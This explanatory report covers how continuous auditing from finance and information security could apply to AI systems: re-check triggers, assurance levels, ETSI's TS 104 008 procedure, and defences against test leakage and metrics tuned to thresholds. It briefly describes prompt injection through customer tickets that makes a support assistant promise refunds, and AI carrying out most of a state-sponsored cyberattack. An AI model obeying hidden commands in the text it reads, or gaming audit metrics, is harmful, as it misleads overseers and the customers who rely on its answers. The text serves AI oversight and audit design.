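Barr-Pulliam summarises two experiments on how external auditors use internal audit work. Davidson and colleagues (2013) found that external auditors relied less on a client's own internal audit team than on an outsourced one when internal auditing was periodic, but relied on both equally when it was continuous. Malaescu and Sutton (2015) found that external auditors relied more on internal teams that audited continuously, and needed fewer hours of their own if the client had no serious weakness in its controls the year before. Neither experiment tested continuous auditing by the external auditors themselves.

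### Known weaknesses and attempted remedies

Too many alarms can make a continuous auditing system useless. If a company makes 100,000 payments a day and a rule wrongly flags 0.5% of them, auditors receive 500 false alarms a day and can easily miss a handful of real errors. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* warns that too many alarms can incapacitate an internal audit department. Raising the alarm threshold reduces alarms, but ISACA's *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management* points out that a fraudulent payment may then go unflagged.

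At Siemens, Alles and colleagues arranged alarms in a hierarchy and sent each to the person whose role it concerned. A hierarchy can reduce 500 alarms caused by one wrong setting to a single alarm about that setting. Other researchers have tried combining several weak signals before alerting anyone. The IIA expects the workload to fall as companies improve their controls and auditors refine their tests, which implies that it will be heaviest in the first months.

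A fixed rule also finds only the kinds of error that its author foresaw. Auditors can add broader comparisons, such as flagging any account whose balance differs by more than 25% from the previous year. These can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a rule for, but they also flag ordinary changes in the business, which adds to the already large number of alerts. Alles and colleagues left some audit steps to people because software could not perform them.

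Staff can learn what a continuous auditing system's rules miss. In a 2017 experiment that Barr-Pulliam describes, Gonzalez and Hoffman found that prompt notices about exceptions improved compliance but also showed managers where the system was weak. When the system was a weak deterrent, managers became more likely to commit fraud in the areas it covered poorly. In a 2018 follow-up, fraud was lowest when a computer found the discrepancy and a person told the manager about it face to face. Telling managers in person makes cheating less comfortable but does not close the gap in the rules.

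Setting up a continuous auditing system is expensive because someone has to describe the audited process in detail. The Bell team needed help from far more experts than it expected, and Vasarhelyi thought the method would probably cost more to start than a traditional audit. He also doubted that most companies would have the data to set good alarm thresholds until they had used such a system. He recommended starting with existing reports and adding embedded modules when the company was replacing its software anyway. The IIA now suggests phasing the work in over two or more years, starting with the most critical systems, and automating a few important tests instead of every step of the old audit.

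The last problem is that when the tests work well, managers start to depend on them. The auditors then end up running one of the company's own controls, which they can no longer judge independently. The IIA's remedy is for auditors to hand the tests over to management, then check whether management runs them properly and responds to the results. Barr-Pulliam found that auditors are more willing to report manipulation when their team separates auditing from advice, which gives this remedy some support. At Siemens, the audit system also had read-only access, so it could not operate the process it was checking.

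### How information security covers the time between audits

Companies that store other people's data face the same problem as AI developers. A customer wants to know whether the service is secure today, but the last audit may have ended months ago. Three widely used schemes combine an independent check with some form of evidence about the period since then.

| Scheme | Independent check | Evidence between checks | Who vouches for the gap |
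|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | An accounting firm reports on a past period, often 6 to 12 months | A bridge letter | The company's management |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body carries out a full audit every three years and a smaller one at least once a year | The company's internal audits and notices of major changes | The company, although the certificate stays in force |
| FedRAMP, traditional route | An accredited assessor tests the service every year | Monthly scans and an updated list of open faults | The provider, with review by government officials |

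SOC 2 is a type of report on controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers whether a company had suitable controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might sample the employees who left during the period and check that the company closed each one's account on time, so a company can't pass just by fixing its controls shortly before the auditor visits.

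A Type 2 report still covers a period that ends on a fixed date. If the period ended on 30 September and a customer asks for assurance in December, the company may send a bridge letter, in which management states that it knows of no material change to its controls since September. The letter usually covers no more than about three months. The auditor does not sign it or test its claims, so the customer has only the company's word for those months.

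ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate lasts three years, and the certification body returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit. This audit covers only part of the system, but it always reviews the company's internal audits and the faults found last time, so a company cannot clear a fault by waiting for the next visit. The company must report significant changes between visits, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

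FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires more between audits. On its traditional route, a provider scans its systems every month and sends the results to the agencies that use the service, with a list of unresolved faults and repair dates. The provider has 30 days to fix a high-risk vulnerability, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. Agency officials review this evidence and decide whether they still accept the risk. The independent assessor normally returns only once a year, so most of the evidence between audits comes from the provider.

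In March 2025, the programme launched FedRAMP 20x, a reform that replaces much of the written description of controls with automated checks that produce machine-readable results. Major updates to a service previously needed approval in advance. Under related rules published in 2025, providers can make many such updates first and notify agencies afterwards, but they must still give notice before changes that transform the service. Agencies should receive newer evidence with less paperwork. They also depend more on the provider's own checks, so the assessor has to establish that those checks work.

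### What carries over to AI

Checks on settings are the easiest to carry over to AI audits. An auditor could record the safety filters, standing instructions and model version a company has approved, and compare them daily with those in use. For Claude Code, this would have flagged the lower reasoning effort and the instruction to keep answers short. It would probably have recorded the update that made the assistant forgetful as an authorised change, because finding the bug required testing the assistant's behaviour.

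Reports that cover a period also suit systems that change often. A report on Claude Code for all of March and April could have covered changes that Anthropic had reversed by the end of April, provided the auditor had tested the product while those changes were in force. Any bridge letter for the following months should list the changes to the model and its filters, because a statement that nothing "material" has changed lets the company decide what counts as material.

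Outside auditors will find continuous auditing harder to carry out, because they have to negotiate with an AI company for every log and test account, whereas a bank's internal auditor has standing access to the bank's records. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors combine periodic reviews, extra reviews after major changes and automated monitoring. The European standards body ETSI has written a procedure for continuous auditing of AI. The financial research offers little guidance on whether an outside party can do continuous auditing well.

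Coverage also differs between financial and AI audits. A financial auditor can test every payment a company made last year. An AI auditor with access to the logs could do the same for past conversations, but the next user may type something nobody has typed before, and the model may give different answers to the same question.

The most basic difference is that a ledger entry has a correct value. If a company pays the same invoice twice, the second payment is clearly an error. No equivalent of the telephone billing equation exists for calculating how many of today's requests a chatbot should refuse. If refusals rise from 2% to 3%, the filter may have become too strict, or more users may be asking for attack code. Two competent reviewers who read every conversation may still disagree about which refusals were right. An AI auditor therefore has to agree with the company, before the checks begin,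 on which answers count as failures and who decides the doubtful cases. Otherwise an automated check can show that the model's behaviour has changed, but not whether it has become worse.

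## Deciding what to re-check, how often, and after which changes

A developer may adjust a chatbot several times during the weeks an audit takes, so an auditor cannot repeat the whole audit after every change. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would review the parts that change slowly once or twice a year, return after releases and serious incidents, and leave the fastest-changing behaviour to automated checks.

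### Three speeds of checking

The periodic review covers how the company makes decisions about safety. Auditors read decision records and interview people to find out who can approve or stop a release, how the company responds to incidents, how it protects its model weights, and whether staff cut corners under pressure. Most of what they learn should still be true months later.

In an event-based review, the auditor checks after a training run, release or incident whether the company applied its own controls and made a sound decision. Automated checks cover the model's API responses, its settings and usage patterns. They log changes and alert the auditor when the system departs from what the audit approved.

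One lead auditor has to combine the three kinds of evidence, because most safety claims depend on all of them. For example, the claim that an assistant will not help users break into computer systems depends on today's filter settings, the test results from the last release, and who has permission to switch the filter off.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), a study of audit teams inside AI companies, supports a similar schedule. The researchers judge that assurance about a model's behaviour decays quickly, because users find new jailbreaks and developers change the model. Assurance about surrounding systems, such as access controls and activity logs, lasts longer, and assurance about governance lasts longest. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they agree with the record of Claude Code, where settings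 changed within days.

Even governance can change between yearly reviews. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and new departments can bring new procedures and reporting lines. A major reorganisation should therefore be grounds for holding the yearly review early.

Threats can change too, even if the company does nothing. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people used its model but still directed the work closely. By November, it had found a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. An auditor who fixed a year's tests in August would probably have spent too little time on attacks the model can carry out by itself. Professional guidance for internal auditors recommends reviewing the audit plan at least every quarter, and external auditors have the same reason to do so.

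More frequent checks also take up the time of the company's safety engineers, who have to answer the auditors' questions, find documents and repair faults, often while preparing the next release. Gomez and colleagues found few examples of full audits every three or six months, even in high-risk industries. They would reserve that pace for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident, when auditors need to see whether a repair has lasted.

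### Conclusions that lapse when their conditions fail

A favourable conclusion should come with validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for it to hold. Examples from Brundage and colleagues include the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. An auditor might approve a chat assistant on condition that it uses the 1 March snapshot, that its filter is at least as strict as it was during the test, and that it cannot run code. If the company then lets the assistant run code, the approval lapses, even though the model is the same.

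Brundage and colleagues call this live certification. Someone keeps an up-to-date record of the conditions and, after a material change, flags or downgrades the certificate until an auditor has reviewed it. The changed system may still be safe, but nobody has checked it yet. They suggest an oversight body could publish each company's current status, so a hospital considering a chatbot in October would see that the approval from March had lapsed.

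A fixed end date is simpler, and it still works if nobody notices a change. Conditions can end an approval sooner when someone does notice. A certificate can use both, lapsing after six months or at the first material change, whichever comes first. (Adverse findings need a different rule.)

Similarly, European aviation rules require an organisation to apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. AI auditors have a harder task because developers change their products more often and the effects may be subtle or appear gradually.

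Certificates that lapse when a system changes also depend on someone reporting the change. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about changes in advance, but a company that buys its model may not know about them. Facchini proposes that every API response identify the version that produced it. A buyer could then spot a replacement on the day it happened, if the provider gave version numbers for the filters and serving software as well as the weights.

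### What the four assurance levels can detect

How much an auditor can say about later changes depends on access and time. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can trust a conclusion.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testing brings out; hidden systems; deliberate concealment |
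| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; decision and incident records; some monitoring | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; extensive monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that undo earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
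| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

At AAL-1, an auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and might report that three weeks of testing through the API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues warn that such conclusions quickly become outdated. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, confirm that it followed its release procedure, and check that the model in use is the one they examined, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs.

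In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given some investment. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They tentatively expected these two levels to become feasible in early and late 2027, respectively, but only if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

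This timetable creates a problem for lapsing certificates. Brundage and colleagues recommend them for audits in general, but their scheme lists certificates that degrade automatically only at AAL-3, as it does the ability to detect most changes that undo old findings. An AAL-1 auditor leaves after a few weeks. Until AAL-3 is feasible, timely lapsing will depend mainly on the company reporting its own changes, so the contract should require these reports. The auditor can also run daily tests through an ordinary customer account, but these tests won't cover models that the company uses only internally.

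### Why "material change" is the hard part

A material change is one large enough that nobody should rely on an earlier conclusion without a new check. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI has no agreed equivalent, such as a threshold for how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new certificate.

The size of a change does not reliably predict its effect. Anthropic's short instruction to keep answers brief made Claude Code's work worse, while a company might move a model to a new data centre without any visible effect on its answers.

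The same effect can also matter to one audit conclusion and not to another. Suppose an assistant passes if testers obtain attack code in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, and a looser filter then doubles their success rate. An assistant that started at 0.2 successes per thousand attempts would rise to 0.4 and still pass, but one that started at 0.7 would rise to 1.4 and fail. Neither increase would affect a finding about who approves releases.

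Small changes can also add up. If each of five updates raises the success rate by 20%, the final rate is about two and a half times the original, even though no single update looked serious. The auditor should compare each new version with the one that passed the audit, not only with the previous version.

The company wants few changes to count as material, while an auditor who charges by the day gains if many do. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting. As with the pass mark, the two sides should agree on what counts as material before the audit.

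A contract could list the changes that suspend an approval immediately, such as new weights, the removal of a filter, or a tool that lets the assistant act outside the chat. For smaller changes, such as a new filter threshold or standing instruction, it could require a short test within a day or two. It could also set a numerical limit, for example suspending the approval if the measured failure rate rises halfway from its starting level to the pass mark. For the assistant that started at 0.2 per thousand, that limit would be 0.6.

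### Comparing the possible triggers

Each possible trigger for a new check misses some important changes. The estimates of false triggers in this table are rough judgements.

| Trigger | What it misses | False triggers |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Changes to filters, instructions, tools and serving software | Few for findings about behaviour; many for findings about governance |
| Changed filter or instruction | Bugs in approved updates; new attacks by users | Many, because companies make frequent small adjustments |
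| New tool or data source | Changes to the model; new ways of combining old tools | Some, because many tools are harmless |
| Measured shift in behaviour | Anything the tests do not cover | From almost none to several a week, depending on the threshold |
| Incident | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Few, but the check comes after the harm |

Three changes affected Claude Code in the spring of 2026: lower reasoning effort, a bug that made the assistant forgetful, and an instruction to keep answers short. Checks on settings would have missed only the bug. A rule to re-check only when the weights change would have missed both the bug and the lower reasoning effort, and would have led to a check of the instruction only because Anthropic released a new model on the same day. A behaviour test could have caught the bug if it had included sessions left idle for more than an hour.

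Repeating a bias audit whenever a model's weights change rarely results in a false alarm. When Facchini compared four models with their successors, the overall pattern of bias differed every time. A shift in measured bias is a less reliable trigger. In Facchini's five-week comparison, a rule to investigate every change of 0.10 or more in the elite premium would have flagged Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Claude's change was statistically clear.

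False alarms increase as the auditor adds measures. If software checks 20 measures a day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the auditor can expect about 73 false alarms a year. If each takes two auditor-days to handle, together they would take up 146 auditor-days.

Re-checking takes less work if a trigger first starts a quick check. For instance, a change to a filter could start an hour-long automatic test, and an auditor would step in only if the results changed or the test did not cover the change. False triggers would then take up less of the auditor's time, but this does not help with changes that no trigger catches.

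Some triggers should concern the company's conduct. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a release that went ahead without the required safety approval. Such a release should start a review of governance even if the model behaves perfectly, because the next model may not.

The auditor also has to decide which systems to watch. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer usually has many models and systems, including internal research models and customer-specific versions with different safeguards. If the auditor follows only the main public product, a riskier version can change without triggering a re-check.

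### New York's yearly audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools and makes employers publish a summary of the latest result. The city's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, does not mention a new audit when the tool changes. On a plain reading of the guidance, an employer could replace the model inside its tool the day after an audit and rely on the old result for another year.

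The guidance also sets no limit on the age of the data in an audit, although the summary must explain where the data came from. A new audit can therefore reuse old data. The law does not require employers to act on a bad result, though they must still obey other laws against discrimination.

Compliance with even the yearly rule appears patchy. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports, containing 116 bias audits, that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. They found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. The other 12 employers or vendors did not necessarily break the law. Some may have stopped using the tool, some reports may have been hard to find, and audits from late 2023 were not yet due for renewal.

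Some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports. Many readers could not have noticed, because employers or auditors often posted the new report at the old web address, overwriting the original. Without version numbers for the tools, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a changed result reflected a changed tool. They recommend that each report give the tool's version number and the dates of the data, and that employers keep old reports available.

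The city did little to enforce the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". City officials examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the state's auditors tested the city's complaints line, 75% of their calls never reached the right department.

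Enforcement may become stricter. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff. Stricter enforcement would lead more companies to complete their audits on time, but a yearly audit would still miss a model change made in the second month after it.

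### Rules based on change in Europe and US medicine

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count.

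This definition rightly looks at the effects of an edit, not its size, but someone has to measure those effects before knowing whether the rule applies. As Facchini notes, the Act attaches these duties to the system, not to a particular model, so replacing the model inside a hiring tool may or may not count. The provider usually makes the first judgement, and for most high-risk uses it also carries out the assessment itself. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so a provider should confirm which date now applies.

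The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, covers the models themselves. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model that poses systemic risk. They must update the report when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after further training, the addition of new tools or a serious incident. If they are making the change themselves, they must finish the update before release. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

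The code therefore combines triggered updates with scheduled ones, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The developer still writes the report and decides when its safety case has weakened. An external auditor could test that judgment by choosing several changes that did not lead to an update and asking for the evidence behind each decision.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some changes authorised in advance. Under its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer submits a plan describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed method. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

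AI audits could use this idea. The company and auditor might agree that the approval remains valid after a change to the filter threshold if the new version passes 2,000 specified tests. Routine updates would then rarely trigger unnecessary re-checks, and the company could not choose an easier test afterwards. The method suits a developer that can predict its own changes, but a company that buys its model cannot plan for a replacement that its provider has not announced.

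### A ten-week audit of an eight-week product

Suppose a developer releases a new version of its assistant every eight weeks, and an auditor starts work on release day. Fieldwork takes six weeks and reporting takes four. The report appears at the end of week ten, two weeks after the next version replaced the one it describes.

This timetable is realistic. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, and Gomez and colleagues describe even "rapid" reviews as taking six to eight weeks. They also cite an average gap of about 110 days between major model releases. At that slower pace, the ten-week report would be current for less than six weeks.

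Suppose four auditors spend six weeks on fieldwork and two of them then spend four weeks writing the report. At five working days a week, that is 120 auditor-days of fieldwork and 40 of reporting, or 160 in total. The developer could pay for a full audit of every release, but in a year with seven releases this would take 1,120 auditor-days, and every report would still arrive two weeks late.

Doubling the fieldwork team would help only a little. If eight auditors could finish in three weeks, the report would appear in week seven and be current for one week.

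A better design divides the work by how often it is done. Three auditors spend four weeks a year reviewing the organisation, and two of them spend two more weeks writing the report. Four auditors test each new version for five days and write a short statement on the last afternoon. Software runs checks every day, and one auditor spends two hours each working day reading the results.

| Work in the first year | Calculation | Auditor-days |
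|---|---|---|
| Yearly review of the organisation | (3 × 20) + (2 × 10) | 80 |
| Five-day test at each release | 7 releases × 4 auditors × 5 days | 140 |
| Setting up the automated checks | Once only | 30 |
| Reading the results | 260 working days × ¼ day | 65 |
| Following up alarms | 10 alarms × 2 days | 20 |
| Total | | 335 |

The new design takes about twice as much work as one traditional audit, but less than a third as much as a full audit of every release. If the auditor publishes the statement a week after testing starts, customers have a current result for seven of every eight weeks, unless a material change invalidates it early. If the developer hands over the new version a week before release, the result can be ready on release day, but the auditor then has to confirm that the released version is the one the team tested.

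Five days of testing cannot replace six weeks and is shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, so the auditor should claim less in its statement. The team can begin by repeating every attack that worked on earlier versions, then test whatever has changed, and spend the remaining time looking for new weaknesses. Once a year, the auditor could add a six-week investigation of a single version, which would take another 120 auditor-days. The developer would replace that version soon afterwards, but the team could reuse any new attacks in every later release test.

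The number of releases has the largest effect on the workload. If the developer releases a new version every four weeks, the release tests take 260 auditor-days a year instead of 140, and customers have a current result for only three weeks in four. Release dates also slip, so the contract should specify how much notice the developer must give and who pays for the four auditors' time if they arrive before the new version is ready.

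## Running automated checks between full audits

The schedule for the eight-week product relies on software that tests the assistant every day. ETSI's technical specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a procedure for deciding what the software measures, which results count as failures and who collects the evidence.

ETSI, one of three standards organisations officially recognised by the EU, released the specification on 27 January 2026. Companies do not have to use the procedure, which ETSI offers as one way to meet the duties in the EU's AI Act. The Act does not require continuous checks of this kind.

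### The ETSI procedure, step by step

The company begins with scoping, in which it lists the requirements that apply to one AI system, including laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. If two conflict, the law comes first and internal policy last. A requirement qualifies only if someone can derive a metric from it and check it continuously. This excludes some important matters, such as whether staff feel free to object to a release, so the yearly review has to cover them.

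The company then turns each requirement into something software can check, a step ETSI calls operationalisation. It sorts the requirements under headings that must include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and unwanted bias, and records the risks under each. For every requirement it sets a metric, a method of measurement and a frequency, and it must justify any pass mark. All this goes into a human-readable file that also configures the testing software. Under ETSI's rules, the assessment no longer covers risks the company decides to accept, so an auditor should ask for a list of them.

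The checks then run in a loop. A cycle can start on a fixed date, when the company releases a new model, or after a warning sign such as a sudden change in the incoming data. Software collects the evidence, compares the results with the thresholds and writes a report. If a result misses its threshold, the system loses its "conformant" status or has it adjusted. The company plans a repair, and the next cycle replaces the follow-up visit of a traditional audit.

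| Step | What it produces | Self-assessment | Third-party assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | A list of applicable requirements | The company | The company; the auditor verifies or accepts the list where applicable |
| Operationalisation | Metrics, thresholds and test methods | The company | The company; the auditor verifies or accepts them where applicable |
| Measurement | Raw results | The company's software | The company's software |
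| Analysis | A list of results outside their limits | The company's software | The company's software |
| Reporting | A report with evidence, and a conformity status | The company reviews its own report and records the status | The auditor examines the report and evidence and decides the status |
| Follow-up | A repair plan and new measurements | The company | The company repairs the fault; the auditor can examine the new results |

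Even in a "third-party assessment" of this kind, the company chooses the metrics and runs the measurements, and the outside auditor works from what the company provides. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body could renew or revoke automatically as results arrive. The company would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for judging it correctly.

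The procedure can help companies that buy their models. A buyer's software can query the supplier's latest assessment and include the result in the buyer's own assessment. A bank, for example, could learn that its supplier's model had failed a check, if the supplier runs such checks and lets customers see the results.

### From a legal phrase to an alert

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Neither sets a numerical limit on how much the software's accuracy may differ between men and women. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) raised this kind of problem when the Act was still a draft, and called for verifiable criteria in place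 of vague concepts.

The company could fill the gap with an entry like this one, which follows ETSI's format.

| Item | Entry for the X-ray software |
|---|---|
| Legal source | AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 |
| Risk | The software misses more pneumonia in women than in men |
| Requirement | The software finds pneumonia about equally often in both groups |
| Metric | The gap between the groups in the share of confirmed cases flagged, in percentage points |
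| Threshold | At most 5 points |
| Data source | Hospital records with confirmed diagnoses, every month; a set of labelled X-rays, at every release |
| Alert | Above 5 points, the status changes and the auditor receives a notice the same day |

In April, hospitals confirm pneumonia in 400 men and 400 women. The software flagged 368 of the men (92%) and 340 of the women (85%). The gap is 7 points, so the check fails and the auditor receives an alert. With samples this size, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the true gap could be below 5. ETSI tells companies to identify such uncertainty, but the company and the auditor still have to agree in advance how to treat a result like this.

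The monthly figure also arrives late, because doctors may need weeks to confirm a diagnosis. Testing on the labelled X-rays produces a result on release day, but only for the kinds of patient in the set.

The law does not set the 5-point limit, and a company that knows its current gap is 4 points has an obvious reason to propose 5. ETSI requires the company to justify the figure based on how customers will use the software, and the auditor can ask it to explain the figure in terms of patients. For example, if 1,000 men and 1,000 women have pneumonia, a 5-point gap means the software misses 50 more women than men.

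ETSI gives two worked examples, both about invented companies. In one, an assistant summarises customer support tickets and must not leak personal data. A scanner searches its outputs and logs for names, email addresses and phone numbers every week and at every release. It finds personal data in 0.3% of outputs and log entries, which is below the 0.5% limit, so the system passes.

The other example is a model that forecasts demand for an online shop. Customers may change their habits, so that the training data no longer resembles current sales. The company measures this change with the population stability index. For each category of data, software takes the current share *p* and the share in the training data *q*, calculates (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*), and adds up the results. If the share of orders under €50 fell from 70% to 45%, and the share of all other orders rose from 30% to 55%, the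 index would be about 0.26.

In ETSI's example, a fictional company sets its limit for the index at 0.20 and measures 0.27. The system becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has eight days to retrain the model. If shoppers returned to their old habits in that time, the index would fall and the system could pass again without being retrained. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence of the retraining as well as a lower index.

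### One prototype and a few earlier attempts

*Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) reviewed the available tools and frameworks, including two toolkits for dealing with bias, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. It scored each one against six criteria taken from research on continuous auditing, most of it from finance. Few of the frameworks were directly suitable for continuous auditing, and many covered only one sector or one type of problem. The researchers thought continuous auditing would mainly suit internal auditors because it needs constant access to the system.

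ETSI's method grew out of work at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes an earlier pilot with two cloud services that banks and regulators could use to exchange sensitive data. Software collected evidence from both services, and the certification body issued a certificate. The pilot covered only some of the security requirements, and security standards for cloud services were already well established.

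In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) later applied the method to an AI system, a prototype that answers questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. The prototype was trained on ROCO, a research collection of radiology images. They assessed it against part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices from IG-NB, an association of German bodies that certify such devices.

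In this method, software takes the measurements, compares them with the thresholds and writes the report. According to ITEA's *Continuous certification for MLOps*, a description of the method from a European research programme, the company still has to define the scope and build the measurements, often by connecting them to its existing tools, and an auditor has to judge whether they are appropriate. Knoblauch and Großmann acknowledge that automation sacrifices some aspects of quality assessment.

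The prototype shows that researchers can turn some written guidelines into measurements. It gives little evidence on whether the checks would find faults sooner than a yearly audit, or whether they would work in a company that wanted to hide something. Even a pass on the whole questionnaire would not have shown compliance with the AI Act. Team-NB (2024), a European association of certification bodies, published the November 2024 version, which leaves the Act's specific requirements for a later revision.

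The method's developers have also done most of the testing and promotion. Großmann chairs ETSI's working group on AI. In *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, Fraunhofer describes its own "key role" in the specification, and it also sells consulting on the method. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) has since extended the design to general-purpose models, but the method still needs a trial by an auditor with no stake in the result.

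### Risks that no metric covers

ETSI's support assistant could pass its privacy check every week while customers learned to make it promise refunds by hiding commands in their tickets. The auditor would see complaints rising even though every measurement stayed within its limit.

Metrics can also miss risks because they measure the wrong stage of a model's life. Daily tests of the public product, for example, do not cover models still in development. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks were emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models.

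After every incident, the auditor should ask which metric ought to have detected it, and add one if none could. ETSI requires the company to have a procedure for updating its metrics, but the metrics go through formal approval again only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements. Users can start using a new trick without any such change, so the contract should schedule regular reviews of the metrics, perhaps quarterly.

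### Test questions that leak into training

Each time an auditor tests a model through the company's API, the company receives the questions. If it later trains a model on its logs, the new model may learn the test questions, even if nobody intended to cheat. The same can happen if someone posts the questions online.

A leak shows up as a difference between the model's scores on old and new questions. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the harmful requests in a test that the auditor has used for a year, but only 85% of newly written requests of the same kind. The company has probably trained the model on the old requests or very similar ones, and the 98% no longer measures how often the model refuses requests it has not seen.

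ETSI's specification does not require hidden or changing tests, so the auditor has to add them. A private test set is one that the auditor writes and does not publish. The contract should forbid the company from training on the auditor's traffic, and the auditor can send some questions through ordinary customer accounts so the company cannot easily identify them.

Even a private question set becomes less reliable with each use, so the auditor should also rotate the questions. With a set of 1,000, the auditor could replace 200 each month and have an entirely new set after five months. The auditor could compare results from one month to the next using the 800 questions that stay. If the company keeps a snapshot of the old model, the auditor can also test it on the 200 new questions to see whether they are harder than the ones they replaced. Publishing the retired questions would let outsiders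 judge whether the test was fair.

Planted markers can provide more direct evidence of a leak. The auditor might invent a person, including a home town and profession, mention them in several test questions, and ask later models about them. A model that gives these details correctly has almost certainly been trained on the audit material. A wrong answer does not rule this out, because models do not memorise everything in their training data, and a company that spots the markers can remove them.

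### Results tuned to the threshold

A company can improve a measurement without improving what the auditor cares about. In ETSI's privacy example, the leak rate includes only the personal data that the scanner detects, so the rate falls if the assistant leaks less or if the scanner misses more leaks.

Planted data can expose this too. Suppose the auditor submits 200 support tickets from invented customers, and the assistant wrongly copies personal details into 10 of its replies. The auditor can easily find these leaks by searching for the invented names and numbers. If the company's scanner flagged only 4 of the 10, it catches about 40% of leaks, so the reported rate of 0.3% would mean a true rate of about 0.75%, which is over the limit. Ten leaks are too few for a precise estimate, and the calculation assumes the scanner raises no false alarms, but the result would justify a larger test.

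Tuning can leave other traces. Results may stay just inside the limit month after month, or the company may change the scanner shortly before a check it would otherwise have failed. The auditor should keep a dated record of every change to a metric, threshold or measuring tool, and rerun the old version alongside the new one for at least one cycle. A second measurement the company does not know about also helps. For the X-ray software, the auditor could privately compare results for patients over and under 65. If the gap between men and women shrinks while the age gap grows, the company may have corrected only the difference it knew the auditor was measuring.

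### Evidence from the company's own pipeline

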